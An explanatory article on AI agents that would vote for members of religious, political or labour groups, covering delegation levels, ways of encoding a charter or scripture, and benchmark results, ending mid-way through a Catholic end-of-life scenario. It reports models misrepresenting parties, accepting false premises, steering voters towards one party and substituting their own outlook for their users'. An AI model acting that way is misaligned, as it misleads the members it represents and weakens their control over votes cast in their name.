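# AI agents that vote for the members of a religious, political or organisational group

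## What a group's voting agent is

A group's voting agent is an AI system that votes for the members of a church, political party, union or association. The group tunes the agent to its own principles, then lets it vote on matters such as a pay deal, a change to the bylaws or the election of a board. So far this is mostly an idea, but the technology it needs exists. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read a long charter alongside a ballot paper and work out which option fits. Researchers have also built agents that argue and rank options for individual people.

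An *AI agent* is software that carries out tasks with some independence, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats autonomy as a key feature separating modern agents from older, specialised systems. In one of its examples, two users want the same holiday accommodation, and one user's assistant gives way in return for a payment it can spend on that user's other requests. An agent's *principal* is the person or body it acts for. A *proxy* is a person or thing with the authority to cast another's vote, so an agent that only gives advice is not a proxy, however much its users rely on it.

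A group's *value set* is the principles and priorities it professes. These can differ a good deal from what its members think. For example, a church may hold to a teaching on contraception that most of its members ignore. The *source text* is the document the value set comes from, such as a scripture, catechism, manifesto or charter. *Encoding* means putting the value set into an AI model through written instructions, passages that the system looks up as it works, or further training. A *group agent* encodes one group's value set and votes for the group's members, whereas a *personal agent* learns one person's views and votes or argues for that person.

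These definitions leave open whether the principal is a person, a group, a text or something else. Suppose a teachers' union ballots its members on an offer that gives current staff a good raise but puts new teachers on a lower scale. Two-tier pay is against the union's charter, but the union's elected executive recommends acceptance because it doubts that a strike would win more. A newly qualified member wants to reject the offer, and a colleague three years from retirement wants the money. Personal agents would vote no for the first and yes for the second. An agent that takes orders from the union, through its executive, would vote yes for both members, while an agent bound to the charter would vote no for both.

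Nothing has malfunctioned in any of these cases, so a better model wouldn't remove the conflict. Someone has to choose the principal before the agent casts its first vote. A text is also a principal only in a loose sense, since people have to give the instructions, notice mistakes and dismiss the agent on its behalf.

### Systems that look similar

Voting-advice websites are the oldest related tools. On Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education runs, visitors mark whether they agree with a few dozen statements, and the site ranks the parties by how well their answers match. A group's voting agent starts from the group's views instead of the voter's and applies them to the voter's ballot.

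The best example of a working personal agent is on Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *Habermolt*). The agent interviews its user and keeps a text file of what it learns. At intervals set by the user, it looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it knows enough about, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the proposed group statements. The user can later edit or withdraw any of this, and the site then recalculates the result. By the time of the paper, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

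The agents were less personal than the design suggests. Opinions they wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions they wrote after an interview on the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents fell back on the model's own outlook when they lacked information about their users. A group's agent could have the same problem on topics its source text doesn't cover.

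A simulated opinion poll also builds a model of each person, but only to estimate what people think. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between random pairs of 67 policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. The models cast no votes, and the volunteers had no agent running on their behalf that they could correct.

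In that study, Gudiño-Rosero compared the models' predictions with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left or right always choose the proposals in the platform of the candidate on their side. This is close to how a party's group agent would vote for its supporters. Models given information about the individual tended to predict that person's choices more accurately than the rule did. However, the volunteers had reported only a political orientation, and party members might well follow the platform more closely.

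A group's voting agent casts votes for the group's members, whereas an AI candidate asks for votes. In the 2024 British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", with an AI persona that would talk to constituents and help decide his votes in Parliament. Such a candidate is supposed to listen to a whole constituency, while a group agent answers to one organisation and doesn't need the approval of anyone outside it.

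The closest thing to a group agent in the research literature is probably in another part of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, which builds "digital twins" (software models of a person or body) of Swiss political parties. Each lawmaker is represented by an agent that draws on a map of their legislative record. The agents from each party deliberate and produce collective statements, and the study tests whether these cover more of the party's internal range of opinion than its official communications do. The digital twins model a party but don't cast votes for its members. They also base the party's position on its politicians' records, whereas a group agent would normally start from the party's professed views.

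### Team Mirai

Japan's Team Mirai party uses AI extensively but leaves the voting to people. The engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded it in 2025, and it won a seat in the upper house that July. In February 2026 it took eleven seats in the lower house with almost 7% of the vote, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026). A citizen describes a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms it is right. If enough people back the idea, it becomes an official proposal that the party's lawmakers may take to the legislature.

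Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* that voters have spent about eight thousand hours with Team Mirai's AI interviewer since 2025. Before the February election, the party collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions through another of its apps. It then went against the major parties on the main campaign issue by proposing to keep the sales tax unchanged and help families by other means.

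That choice doesn't quite fit the Cooperative AI Foundation's account, in which the party stays neutral where opinion is split and lets people vote on the question directly. People made the decision either way. The party's votes in parliament also have some influence, because the ruling bloc lacks a majority in the upper house. Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that the party reaffirmed at its first convention, in July 2026, that it would cooperate with either side case by case. Human legislators cast the party's votes, and its AI tools do not hold anyone's proxy.

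### Four degrees of delegation

How much a member hands over is a separate matter from whose values the agent follows. It helps to distinguish four degrees.

| Degree | What the agent does | If the member does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining | Describes the ballot and what each option would change | No vote |
| Recommending | Names the option that best fits the value set | No vote |
| Default vote | Enters a vote that the member can change before the count | The agent's vote counts |
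| Binding vote | Casts a vote that the member cannot change | The agent's vote counts |

Team Mirai also has an app that explains bills before parliament by summarising them and answering questions about them. The higher degrees exist mainly as proposals. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Sanders and Schneier, describes first an assistant that recommends candidates, then a proxy that votes. The proxy would need to ask its owner only when the owner's past behaviour didn't make the answer clear.

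The largest step is from recommending a vote to casting one by default, because from that point members who do nothing still have votes cast for them. In an association of 10,000 members where 1,000 usually vote, a group agent that enters a default vote for everyone else controls 9,000 votes, and the members who turn up can't outvote it even if they all agree. The right to override the agent only matters if members know about the vote in time and bother to use it. Habermolt has a mild form of this problem. Its users may be unaware of most discussions their agents join, so the site sends each user a weekly email about the recent action that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

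Default votes have some theoretical support. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a model of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In the model, artificial delegates learned how each participant votes and stood in for those who were absent. The results were similar to those under full turnout, and the delegates rarely produced an outcome that would have lost without them. This support doesn't extend to a group agent, because the delegates had learned each absent person's own voting habits, whereas a group agent would apply a single set of values to all absent members.

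### From augmented democracy to one agent per citizen

The modern version of the idea goes back to César Hidalgo, director of the Center for Collective Learning. In the question-and-answer page *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo dates it to a conversation in Santiago de Chile on January 11, 2018. He gave the public talk at the TED2018 conference, according to MIT Media Lab's *Augmented Democracy*. His argument starts from low turnout in online direct democracy. Madrid let residents decide on about €30 million of public investment, but only a few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo concluded that people lack time and attention rather than a channel of communication, and proposed giving each person a digital twin.

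The twin would predict how its user would vote on a bill. It would learn from questionnaires, from the user's corrections and, with permission, from data such as reading habits. Users would pick the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch at any time. Hidalgo wanted the first systems to be unofficial and non-binding, and thought the technology of the time was not ready to produce competent twins.

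Hidalgo remarks that if every twin ran the same algorithm, and that algorithm copied the vote of the user's elected representative, the result would be exactly today's democracy. If the algorithm instead followed a church's teaching or a union's charter, the twins would become a group agent. They would cast every member's vote the same way, whatever the members thought, which is a *bloc vote*.

Later proposals kept the agent personal and gave it more power. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. The agents would process and vote on each legislative proposal, and each owner would decide how much freedom to allow and when to step in. Lavi's most pressing worry is that leaders would have to build the system and then surrender their own power to it, which makes the plan "speculative" or even "paradoxical". This objection largely does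 not apply to a group agent, but that is not reassuring, because the leaders who build one may end up with more power than before.

The proposals of 2026 are more guarded. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses agents that could attend public deliberations and lawmaking for people who can't, perhaps up to the federal level, but suggests that we probably wouldn't want AI to replace human participation entirely. In an experiment reported in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 people tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. They most preferred joining the discussion themselves, followed by being represented by an agent of their own, and then giving input to a single AI that reasoned alone. At a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, co-hosted by the Cooperative AI Foundation, participants generally agreed that AI works best when it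 supports human decisions.

### Where an agent's vote could count

Private organisations write many of their own voting rules, so an agent's vote could count there first. This could happen in associations whose bylaws allow proxies, at shareholder meetings (the subject of *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025)) and in blockchain organisations, whose members vote through software. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that a single capable agent could gather many people's votes in a blockchain organisation. If the rules require a human proxy, an officer could hold the proxies and vote as the agent directs.

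AI agents cannot act as proxies in public elections. Britain and France let an absent voter appoint a proxy, but the proxy has to be another person with the right to vote. A church's or party's agent can therefore explain the choices and recommend one, but the member has to cast the vote.

A single news search in early December 2026 found no church, party or union that lets an AI agent cast its members' votes, but a small association could be doing this without press coverage.

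Only a minority of voters use AI even for advice. The most recent survey, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, although about half use chatbots for something. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults for it from October 12 to 18. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a slightly earlier poll in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. The earlier figures may be higher largely because that poll also counted people who only planned to ask.

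## How a scripture or manifesto becomes a vote

Most source texts set out general principles, while a ballot concerns a particular budget, building or candidate. Encoding must connect the two, and people make many of the decisions this involves before the model receives its first ballot.

### From text to vote, step by step

The group first chooses its source texts. A Catholic association could use the Catechism, papal encyclicals, its bishops' statements or all of these. A party could use its founding programme, its latest manifesto or its conference resolutions. The texts will contradict each other in places, so the group also needs rules for which text takes priority. It might decide that newer texts override older ones, that specific rules override general principles, or that a vote of the members overrides a decision of the executive. These priority rules can conflict too, for example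 when a specific rule from 1990 contradicts a general principle from 2020.

The group then puts the texts into the model, using one or more of the four methods compared below. When a ballot arrives, the agent has to work out what the measure would do. Proposals often come with a preamble that argues for them, which makes this harder. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), which tests models on parliamentary motions, keeps only the operative clauses (the parts that propose an action) because the rest often contains persuasive language. A group agent could do the same, as long as it keeps the facts it needs, such as the cost.

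Next, the agent looks for passages that bear on the measure. It can read a ten-page charter in full each time, but it needs to search a scripture or decades of resolutions. Even when a text fits into the prompt, reading it in one go may not work best. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, had models place 18 British party manifestos on economic and social policy scales. When the models rated each sentence separately and the researchers averaged the results, the best models' estimates correlated with experts' ratings at above 0.90. Giving a model the whole manifesto in a single prompt worked less well. Placing a text on a scale is easier than applying it to a ballot, but the result is a reason to have an agent check a measure clause by clause.

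If the relevant passages all point the same way, the agent follows them. If they conflict, it applies the group's ranking. It then returns one of four answers: yes, no, abstain or "ask the member". Asking makes sense when the texts don't settle the matter and there is still time for a reply. Abstaining is a fallback and isn't always neutral, because an abstention has the same effect as a no when a measure needs a majority of all members.

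Knowing when not to answer is a separate skill from answering correctly, so a group would need to test its agent for both. *Sacred or Synthetic?*, by Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, tests both skills on Islamic rulings, sorted by the four major Sunni schools of thought.

### A worked example

Suppose a hillwalkers' association with 6,000 members has a charter of three clauses:

1. The association works to open the hills to everyone, whatever their age or physical ability.
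2. The association opposes new construction on wild land.
3. The association does not borrow money.

Its members are voting on whether to spend £60,000 of its reserves on a two-kilometre, wheelchair-accessible gravel path across an untouched bog. The agent finds that clause 3 doesn't forbid this, since spending reserves isn't borrowing. Building the path would further clause 1 but go against clause 2.

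The charter doesn't rank its clauses. With the same model, charter and ballot, the agent votes yes if the association puts access first and no if it puts wild land first. If the agent enters default votes for all 6,000 members, swapping two lines in a settings file reverses all of them.

A strict ranking can also give silly results. With wild land first, the agent would oppose a single handrail that let hundreds more people reach a summit. The association could use weights instead. Say the agent rates the path on each clause from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour), and gives it +0.8 for access and −0.5 for wild land. With weights *a* for access and *w* for wild land, the total is

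0.8*a* − 0.5*w*

and the agent votes yes if this is above zero. With equal weights of 1 the total is +0.3, so the vote is yes. If wild land counts double, the total is −0.2 and the vote is no. The switch comes when wild land counts 1.6 times as much as access.

Near that point, small differences in the model's judgment also matter. If wild land counts 1.5 times as much, the total is +0.05, but rating wild land −0.55 instead of −0.5 would make it −0.025. The association could therefore tell the agent to ask the member whenever the total falls between, say, −0.25 and +0.25. The calculation doesn't settle whether a gravel path is "construction", and members may disagree about how to read the clause.

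### Four ways to put the text into the model

| Method | What the builder does | Main cost | What members can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written guide | Puts a statement of the value set into the prompt | Careful writing and testing | The whole guide, in plain language |
| Retrieval | Stores the texts and has the system look up passages for each ballot | Preparing the texts for search | The passages found for each vote |
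| Fine-tuning | Continues the model's training on the group's texts, answers or speeches | Collecting enough examples | The examples and the resulting votes |
| Training against principles | Has a model grade practice answers against written principles, then trains on the grades | Repeated grading and training | The principles, the grades and the resulting votes |

A group can combine these methods. For most groups, a written guide plus retrieval is probably the best place to start, because members can read the rules and the retrieved passages. They can't read a fine-tuned model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the same way.

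### Written guides and the imitation of ISS

A written guide is text that the model receives before each ballot. It can be as short as one page, like the guides to religious traditions that Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) use in *FaithfulBench*. Using a guide costs little. In 2024, Le Mens and Gallego paid $1.50 to have GPT-4 rate 900 tweets, compared with £1,626 for human raters.

The most relevant test of this method is in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, by the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall. Hall tried to reproduce the recommendations of ISS, a firm that advises investment funds on how to vote at company meetings. He wrote a prompt containing ISS's principles, such as accountable boards and executive pay that reflects performance, and gave it to the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 with 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right prompt, the model's recommendations matched those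 of ISS on over 90% of the proposals.

This is close to what a group agent would do, since the model applied one organisation's principles to a series of real ballots. But the sample is small, so if the model matched ISS on 32 of the 35 proposals, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Hall also seems to have tested different prompts on the same 35 proposals, which would make the best prompt look better than it is. ISS makes recommendations on thousands of proposals a year, so the model may have picked up some of the firm's habits in training. A local union has no such record for a model to learn from or be checked against.

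The match with ISS also depended heavily on how Hall worded the instructions. Emphasising "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability" noticeably changed the rate of agreement. These phrases stand for different philosophies, so some change is reasonable. But a charter is often vague enough that either phrase could pass as a fair summary, and whoever writes the guide may not realise that the choice affects votes. Hall similarly points out that someone still has to decide which principles JPMorgan's planned voting system, Proxy IQ, follows. Rewording a proposal without changing its effect could also flip an agent's vote.

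A group could check for this weakness by running past ballots through several equally fair versions of its guide. Where the versions produce different votes, the charter probably doesn't settle the question and the agent should ask the member. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) describes a simple tool Hall built that would help. Users edit a "constitution" on one side of the screen and see the chatbot's voting advice change on the other.

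Guides may also work better for some groups than others. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), prompted models predicted the votes of centre-left and progressive groups best and generally did worst on groups at the political extremes.

### Retrieval from manifestos

With retrieval, the system splits the source texts into passages and searches them for each ballot, often by comparing meanings instead of exact words. It then gives the model the best matches along with the question. Members can see which passages the system retrieved, but that doesn't prove what decided the vote.

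Two chatbots for Germany's 2025 federal election, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, worked this way, with poor results. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) compared the chatbots' answers about where parties stood on the 38 statements in Wahl-O-Mat with the parties' own answers. Wahl.Chat differed from the parties in 25% of cases and WAHLWEISE in more than 50%. Wahl.Chat gave the opposite of the party's answer in about 5.5% of cases. Presumably, in most of the other cases where it differed, either the chatbot or the party was neutral. Some differences may also arise because a party answered a question that its manifesto doesn't cover.

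In one of the outright reversals, the liberal FDP agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat inferred that it would disagree. It based this on the party's support for climate-friendly heating, carbon trading and openness to different technologies. Even if every passage it relied on was accurate, the vote could still be wrong, because the model had to guess how the party weighs its principles against each other.

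In another case, the chatbot gave opposite answers depending on how the researchers phrased the question. When they asked whether the right-wing AfD was for, against or neutral on facial recognition at railway stations, the chatbot answered that the party was against it and wanted to limit surveillance. When they asked simply whether the party agreed, the chatbot answered that the AfD wanted modern search technology for the police, which could include facial recognition. Each phrasing may have brought up a different passage. If so, this is the hillwalkers' problem again, except that the search settled the conflict without anyone noticing. A group agent should therefore look for passages on both sides of a measure before it applies the ranking.

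These tools ran on models from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of inference, but their votes would still be guesses where the manifesto doesn't settle the question.

### Fine-tuning on texts and speeches

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on examples from the group. This can be done on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, as Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) did in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*. They reduced the computing resources needed by training a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model.

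The researchers wanted models for five positions in US politics: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right. They gathered 250,760 statements by 447 politicians and assigned each politician to a position based on the bills they had sponsored or co-sponsored. They turned the statements into questions and answers for training, and added sentences from the Democratic and Republican manifestos, AI-written sentences for the centre, and 3,264 bills. They trained three small models, with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, first on a broad leaning and then on a specific position.

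Fine-tuning separated distant positions well. On the Political Compass, a questionnaire with scales from −10 to 10, models given only a prompt placed the progressive left 2.44 points to the left of the centre, while fine-tuned models placed it 7.38 points to the left. Neighbouring positions remained hard to tell apart. On the economic scale, the fine-tuned models put only about 1.0 point between the progressive left and the left wing, and 1.9 between the right wing and the conservative right. Neither difference was statistically significant.

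The test closest to voting asked the models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills in Congress. Paschalides and colleagues turned the answers into a score from 0 (furthest left) to 1 (furthest right), which allows a comparison with real politicians. For the model Llama-3, the results on the left were as follows:

| | Progressive left | Left wing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real members of Congress (average) | 0.114 | 0.246 |
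| Llama-3 with a prompt only | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3 after fine-tuning | 0.263 | 0.277 |

After fine-tuning, the two left-leaning versions acted almost alike, and a simple prompt came much closer than fine-tuning to matching the real politicians. Fine-tuning helped this model in the centre and on the right. So the study's general conclusion that fine-tuning works much better than prompting doesn't hold for every political position on the task that matters most here. The researchers also told the models which party each bill's sponsor belonged to. A model could have relied on that label instead of the bill's content, just as a group agent could vote according to who proposed a motion.

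If models blur similar groups in this way, agents for two neighbouring parties or denominations could cast nearly the same votes. That would be a serious failure, because the differences may be why members chose one group over the other. The models in the study are small and now old, and larger ones may distinguish similar groups better.

Another weakness of training on speeches is that a model could learn to sound like a Labour MP and still vote the wrong way. In *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) fine-tuned five models on 447,778 speeches from the British Parliament and had them write new ones. Fine-tuning significantly improved the scores in 45 of 70 comparisons, and four of the five models came closer to the typical language of the party they were meant to represent. But the scores measure how a speech sounds, and no human readers checked the speeches.

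The amount of material also varied between parties. The Conservatives had 263,513 speeches and Labour 108,831. Koniaris and colleagues left out any affiliation with fewer than 1,000, which cut the number of affiliations from 28 to 11. Results for the smaller groups varied more from model to model. But one model did well on the bishops who sit in the House of Lords, and the researchers think a coherent outlook helps. That is mildly encouraging for churches, although few congregations have a thousand recorded speeches.

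Answers to political questionnaires are closer to votes than speeches are, because each answer responds to a specific proposal. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) uses 100,000 comments that Swiss parliamentary candidates wrote for the voting-advice site smartvote. Much less data is available for whole parties. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) uses 60 questions for each of six Swiss parties, 48 for training and 12 for testing. An agent trained on candidates' comments would learn the politicians' views instead of the party's value set, which is also a limitation of the digital twins of Swiss parties.

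### Training against written principles

The remaining method trains the model on invented ballots. The model produces a vote and an explanation for each one, and a second model, or another copy of the same one, scores the answer against the written principles. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic has used a version of this method, called constitutional AI, to shape the general behaviour of its chatbots.

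This method suits small groups because it needs a good charter and plenty of practice questions instead of thousands of old speeches. Its weak point is the grader, which has to interpret the charter. If the grader misreads "construction on wild land", the agent will learn the same misreading in training, and members will find it harder to spot than a bad sentence in a written guide.

Hall suspects that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could bring the model's agreement with ISS close to 100%, but didn't try it. Unlike grading a model against principles, rewarding it for matching ISS's past recommendations would train it to copy them, including any that went against ISS's stated policy.

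### Japan's 2026 election

If an agent can search the web, material from outside the group's texts can also influence its vote. An experiment during Japan's general election of February 2026 suggests how this might happen. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 profiles of imaginary voters to five models in the last week of the campaign. Each profile gave a gender, a region and an urban or rural home. Most also included an opinion on one of 12 issues, such as defence spending or nuclear power. The models had to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties.

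The opinions shifted recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with at most 7 for demographic details. Left-leaning opinions pushed all five models towards the Japanese Communist Party. For example, opposition to changing the constitution raised the party's share of recommendations by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model, even though two other left-wing parties, the Social Democratic Party and Reiwa, are just as left-leaning on that issue.

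Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the sources the models could reach. The Communist Party's website, which includes its newspaper *Akahata*, is fully open, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect web pages for AI systems. The party's site was among the most cited sources. Party websites were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. When the researchers asked models to sort web addresses into news media and public relations, some often classified *Akahata* as news, which is partly defensible because it looks and reads like a newspaper.

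Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) goes further and states that the accessible sources drove the results. The evidence for that is mixed. The two versions of Grok drew mostly on national newspapers, yet showed the largest shifts to the Communists on the constitution. In March, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment on four of the models with web search turned off. The shift to the Communists became much smaller in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok.

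Search made little difference to newer models' advice either. Left-leaning opinions raised the Communists' share by 56 points with search and 60 without it in GPT-5.4, and by 43 and 42 points in Claude Opus 4.6. So the pages that some models could reach probably shaped their advice, while other models had a tendency that came from training and didn't depend on search. An open party newspaper might have influenced the training too, since developers train models on web pages, but the experiment didn't test this.

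### Groups whose texts are hard to find or read

The models in Japan chose a party for a voter, whereas a group agent already has a fixed group. A group that builds its own agent can also supply the texts directly, so it depends less on the open web than the Japanese parties did. The group should probably limit the agent's web searches to facts about the measure, so that an opponent's description of the group's beliefs doesn't end up in the prompt next to the charter.

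Supplying the texts only helps if a machine can read them. Many associations keep their rules in scanned typescripts, handwritten minutes or several languages. A scan that loses the word "not" reverses a rule. An archive may also contain a resolution that the members repealed years ago, with nothing on the page to show it. Fixing these problems takes clerical work: cleaning the text, numbering the clauses, adding dates and recording which decisions replaced earlier ones. Some groups would have to write a text first. Many Quakers, for example, reject fixed creeds, and writing one for an agent would change what they wanted to encode.

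Members who ask an ordinary chatbot how their union or church would want them to vote are in a weaker position, because the chatbot has to rely on its training and whatever it can find. It is likely to represent new and small groups poorly. When the imaginary Japanese voters gave no opinion, all five models recommended Team Mirai and the right-wing party Sanseito less than their election results would suggest. The training data of at least three of the models ended before Team Mirai existed.

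Hall expects parties that AI systems can't easily read to become invisible to a growing share of voters. Hall and Stanford FSI want election commissions or other nonpartisan bodies to publish party positions in a comparable, machine-readable form. Voting-advice sites already collect such data by asking parties directly. Wahl.Chat wouldn't have had to infer the FDP's position on heating if its files had included the party's own answer.

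A group could do the same for its agent by publishing a short statement on each ballot measure. Some evidence suggests this would work. As a comparison for its main method, *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* predicts that a whole group will vote for a proposal if the group's main spokesperson speaks favourably about it. This simple rule scored about 0.76 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. But if the agent follows such a statement every time, the person who writes the statement decides the vote, and the scripture or charter has little influence.

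## How faithfully models follow a religion or a party

*Fidelity* is how closely an agent's votes match what its value set or its principal requires. If a union's charter determines how to vote on 50 past ballots and the agent votes that way on 45, its fidelity on those ballots is 90%. Hall's comparison with ISS is probably the closest published test of this kind. Most other evidence comes from tests of religious knowledge and religious advice, and from predictions of how politicians will vote.

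These tests measure three different abilities, and a model can have any one of them and lack the others. Suppose an association of Catholic nurses votes on whether to fund a hospice that also refers patients for assisted dying. The agent needs to know that the Church rejects euthanasia and supports palliative care. It has to apply this doctrine to a hospice that provides palliative care but also makes these referrals. It also has to keep to its answer after reading an argument in the ballot's preamble that a no vote would be cruel.

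*Default values* are the values a model expresses when nobody has told it whose to follow. They matter for a group agent because it probably relies on them for questions the source text doesn't address.

### Knowledge of Islamic law

Sunni Muslims follow four main schools of law, which often answer the same question differently. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, while the Hanafi and Maliki schools don't. An agent for a Maliki association needs the Maliki ruling, because a general "Islamic" answer could be wrong.

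Atif and colleagues asked six models 120 questions, mostly about worship, once for each school of Islamic law, in both English and Arabic. The best model, GPT-4o, gave a fully correct answer 46% of the time in English and 28% in Arabic, even though the questions come from an Arabic encyclopedia. In English it got 56% of the Hanafi rulings right but 37% of the Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. If so, a Maliki association could put as much effort into its agent as a Hanafi one and still get noticeably less accurate answers.

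Those models are now old. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 718 questions from 38 legal texts. The questions cover seven schools of Islamic law, three of them Shia. GPT-5 did best, with 68% of its answers fully correct and 21% counted as hallucinations. That count covers every wrong answer, as well as partly correct answers that include invented details.

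The 68% is an average of 13 task scores, so a task with 5 questions counts as much as one with 267. If every question counts equally, GPT-5 scores about 77%. The difference comes mainly from the largest task, information extraction, on which GPT-5 scored 94%.

The models did worst on questions that needed an exact answer. GPT-5 correctly answered 47% of questions that asked for a full list of legal conditions, and 71% of those about general legal maxims. A group agent with the same weakness might follow a charter's general principles but miss that a rule change needs two-thirds of the vote.

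Giving the agent the text should help a lot here. Elmahjub and colleagues had the models answer from memory. Adding worked examples to the prompt changed overall scores by between −3.6 and +4.2 percentage points. But such examples mostly show what a good answer looks like and don't supply the missing rule, so this result isn't evidence against retrieving the text.

Fifty-one of the questions contained a false premise. For example, when asked for the eight conditions that the jurist Abu Hanifa set for a type of advance-payment sale, Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, although he set six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 4 of the 51 false premises, whereas GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. Ballots can also contain false premises, such as a motion that cites a clause that doesn't support it. A group could easily test whether its agent accepts them by inserting false claims about its charter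 into old ballots.

The models also rarely declined to answer. When the prompt included worked examples, none of the nine declined on more than 4% of questions. Atif and colleagues tried to encourage caution by telling models to answer "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". On a subset of 48 questions per language, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the time in Arabic and made almost no mistakes. In English, it declined 20% of the time and got about 40% wrong. GPT-4o never declined in English and got about 45% wrong.

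So a group shouldn't rely on telling its agent to ask the member when it is unsure. A rule that people can check would be safer, such as requiring the agent to ask the member whenever the search finds no clause relevant to the measure.

### FaithfulBench

FaithfulBench, which Kadous and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most detailed test of whether models apply a doctrine and hold to it. It has 555 scenarios from eight traditions, including secular philosophy as a comparison. The number of scenarios per tradition ranges from 36 for Protestantism to 140 for Sunni Islam. In each one, a person asks for advice on a dilemma in their life, and a scoring note cites passages from the tradition's texts and states which course the advice should favour.

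The model answers, the user pushes back once, and the model answers again. The user might ask the model to leave religion out of it, insist, cite a false religious authority, plead a good cause, flatter the model or make a personal appeal. Two models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, score the advice from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from the tradition would endorse).

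Kadous and colleagues tested five models under three conditions:

- **Unstated:** the model receives no information about the user's faith beyond the dilemma itself.
- **Stated:** one line tells the model that the user is, for example, a practising Catholic who wants to live by their faith.
- **Guided:** the model receives a one-page guide to giving advice in that tradition.

With six kinds of pushback for every scenario, this came to 49,950 conversations. The average scores after the pushback were:

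| Traditions | Unstated | Stated | Guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buddhism, Taoism, secular philosophy | +0.45 | +0.63 | +0.85 |
| Eastern Christianity, Judaism, Protestantism | +0.10 | +0.55 | +0.84 |
| Roman Catholicism, Sunni Islam | −0.03 | +0.40 | +0.71 |

Kadous and colleagues formed the three tiers after seeing the results. They label the bottom tier "high-normativity" because its scenarios more often call for a binding ruling. When no faith was stated, this tier's score was too close to zero to say whether the advice was harmful or helpful on balance.

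Much of the improvement came from the single line naming the faith. This suggests that the models often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it until the prompt identified whom they were advising. A group agent always has this information, so the stated and guided columns are the relevant ones. A model in the stated condition resembles an agent whose only instruction is to vote for a Catholic association, and a model in the guided condition resembles one with a written guide.

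The choice of model also made a big difference. With the guide, Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, both averaged +0.95 across the eight traditions, while Qwen3-235B averaged +0.37. On Judaism, Qwen scored +0.01 even with the guide. Leaving Qwen out raises the guided average for Catholicism and Sunni Islam to about +0.86, still below the +0.96 in the top row of the table.

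### A Catholic deciding for a dying father

In one of the Catholic scenarios, the user is the medical proxy for their father, who is dying of pancreatic cancer. Assisted dying is legal where they live. The user's two siblings favour it and expect a decision by Friday. The user is the only one of the three who still practises the faith, and can't tell whether their own hesitation is "wisdom or fear".

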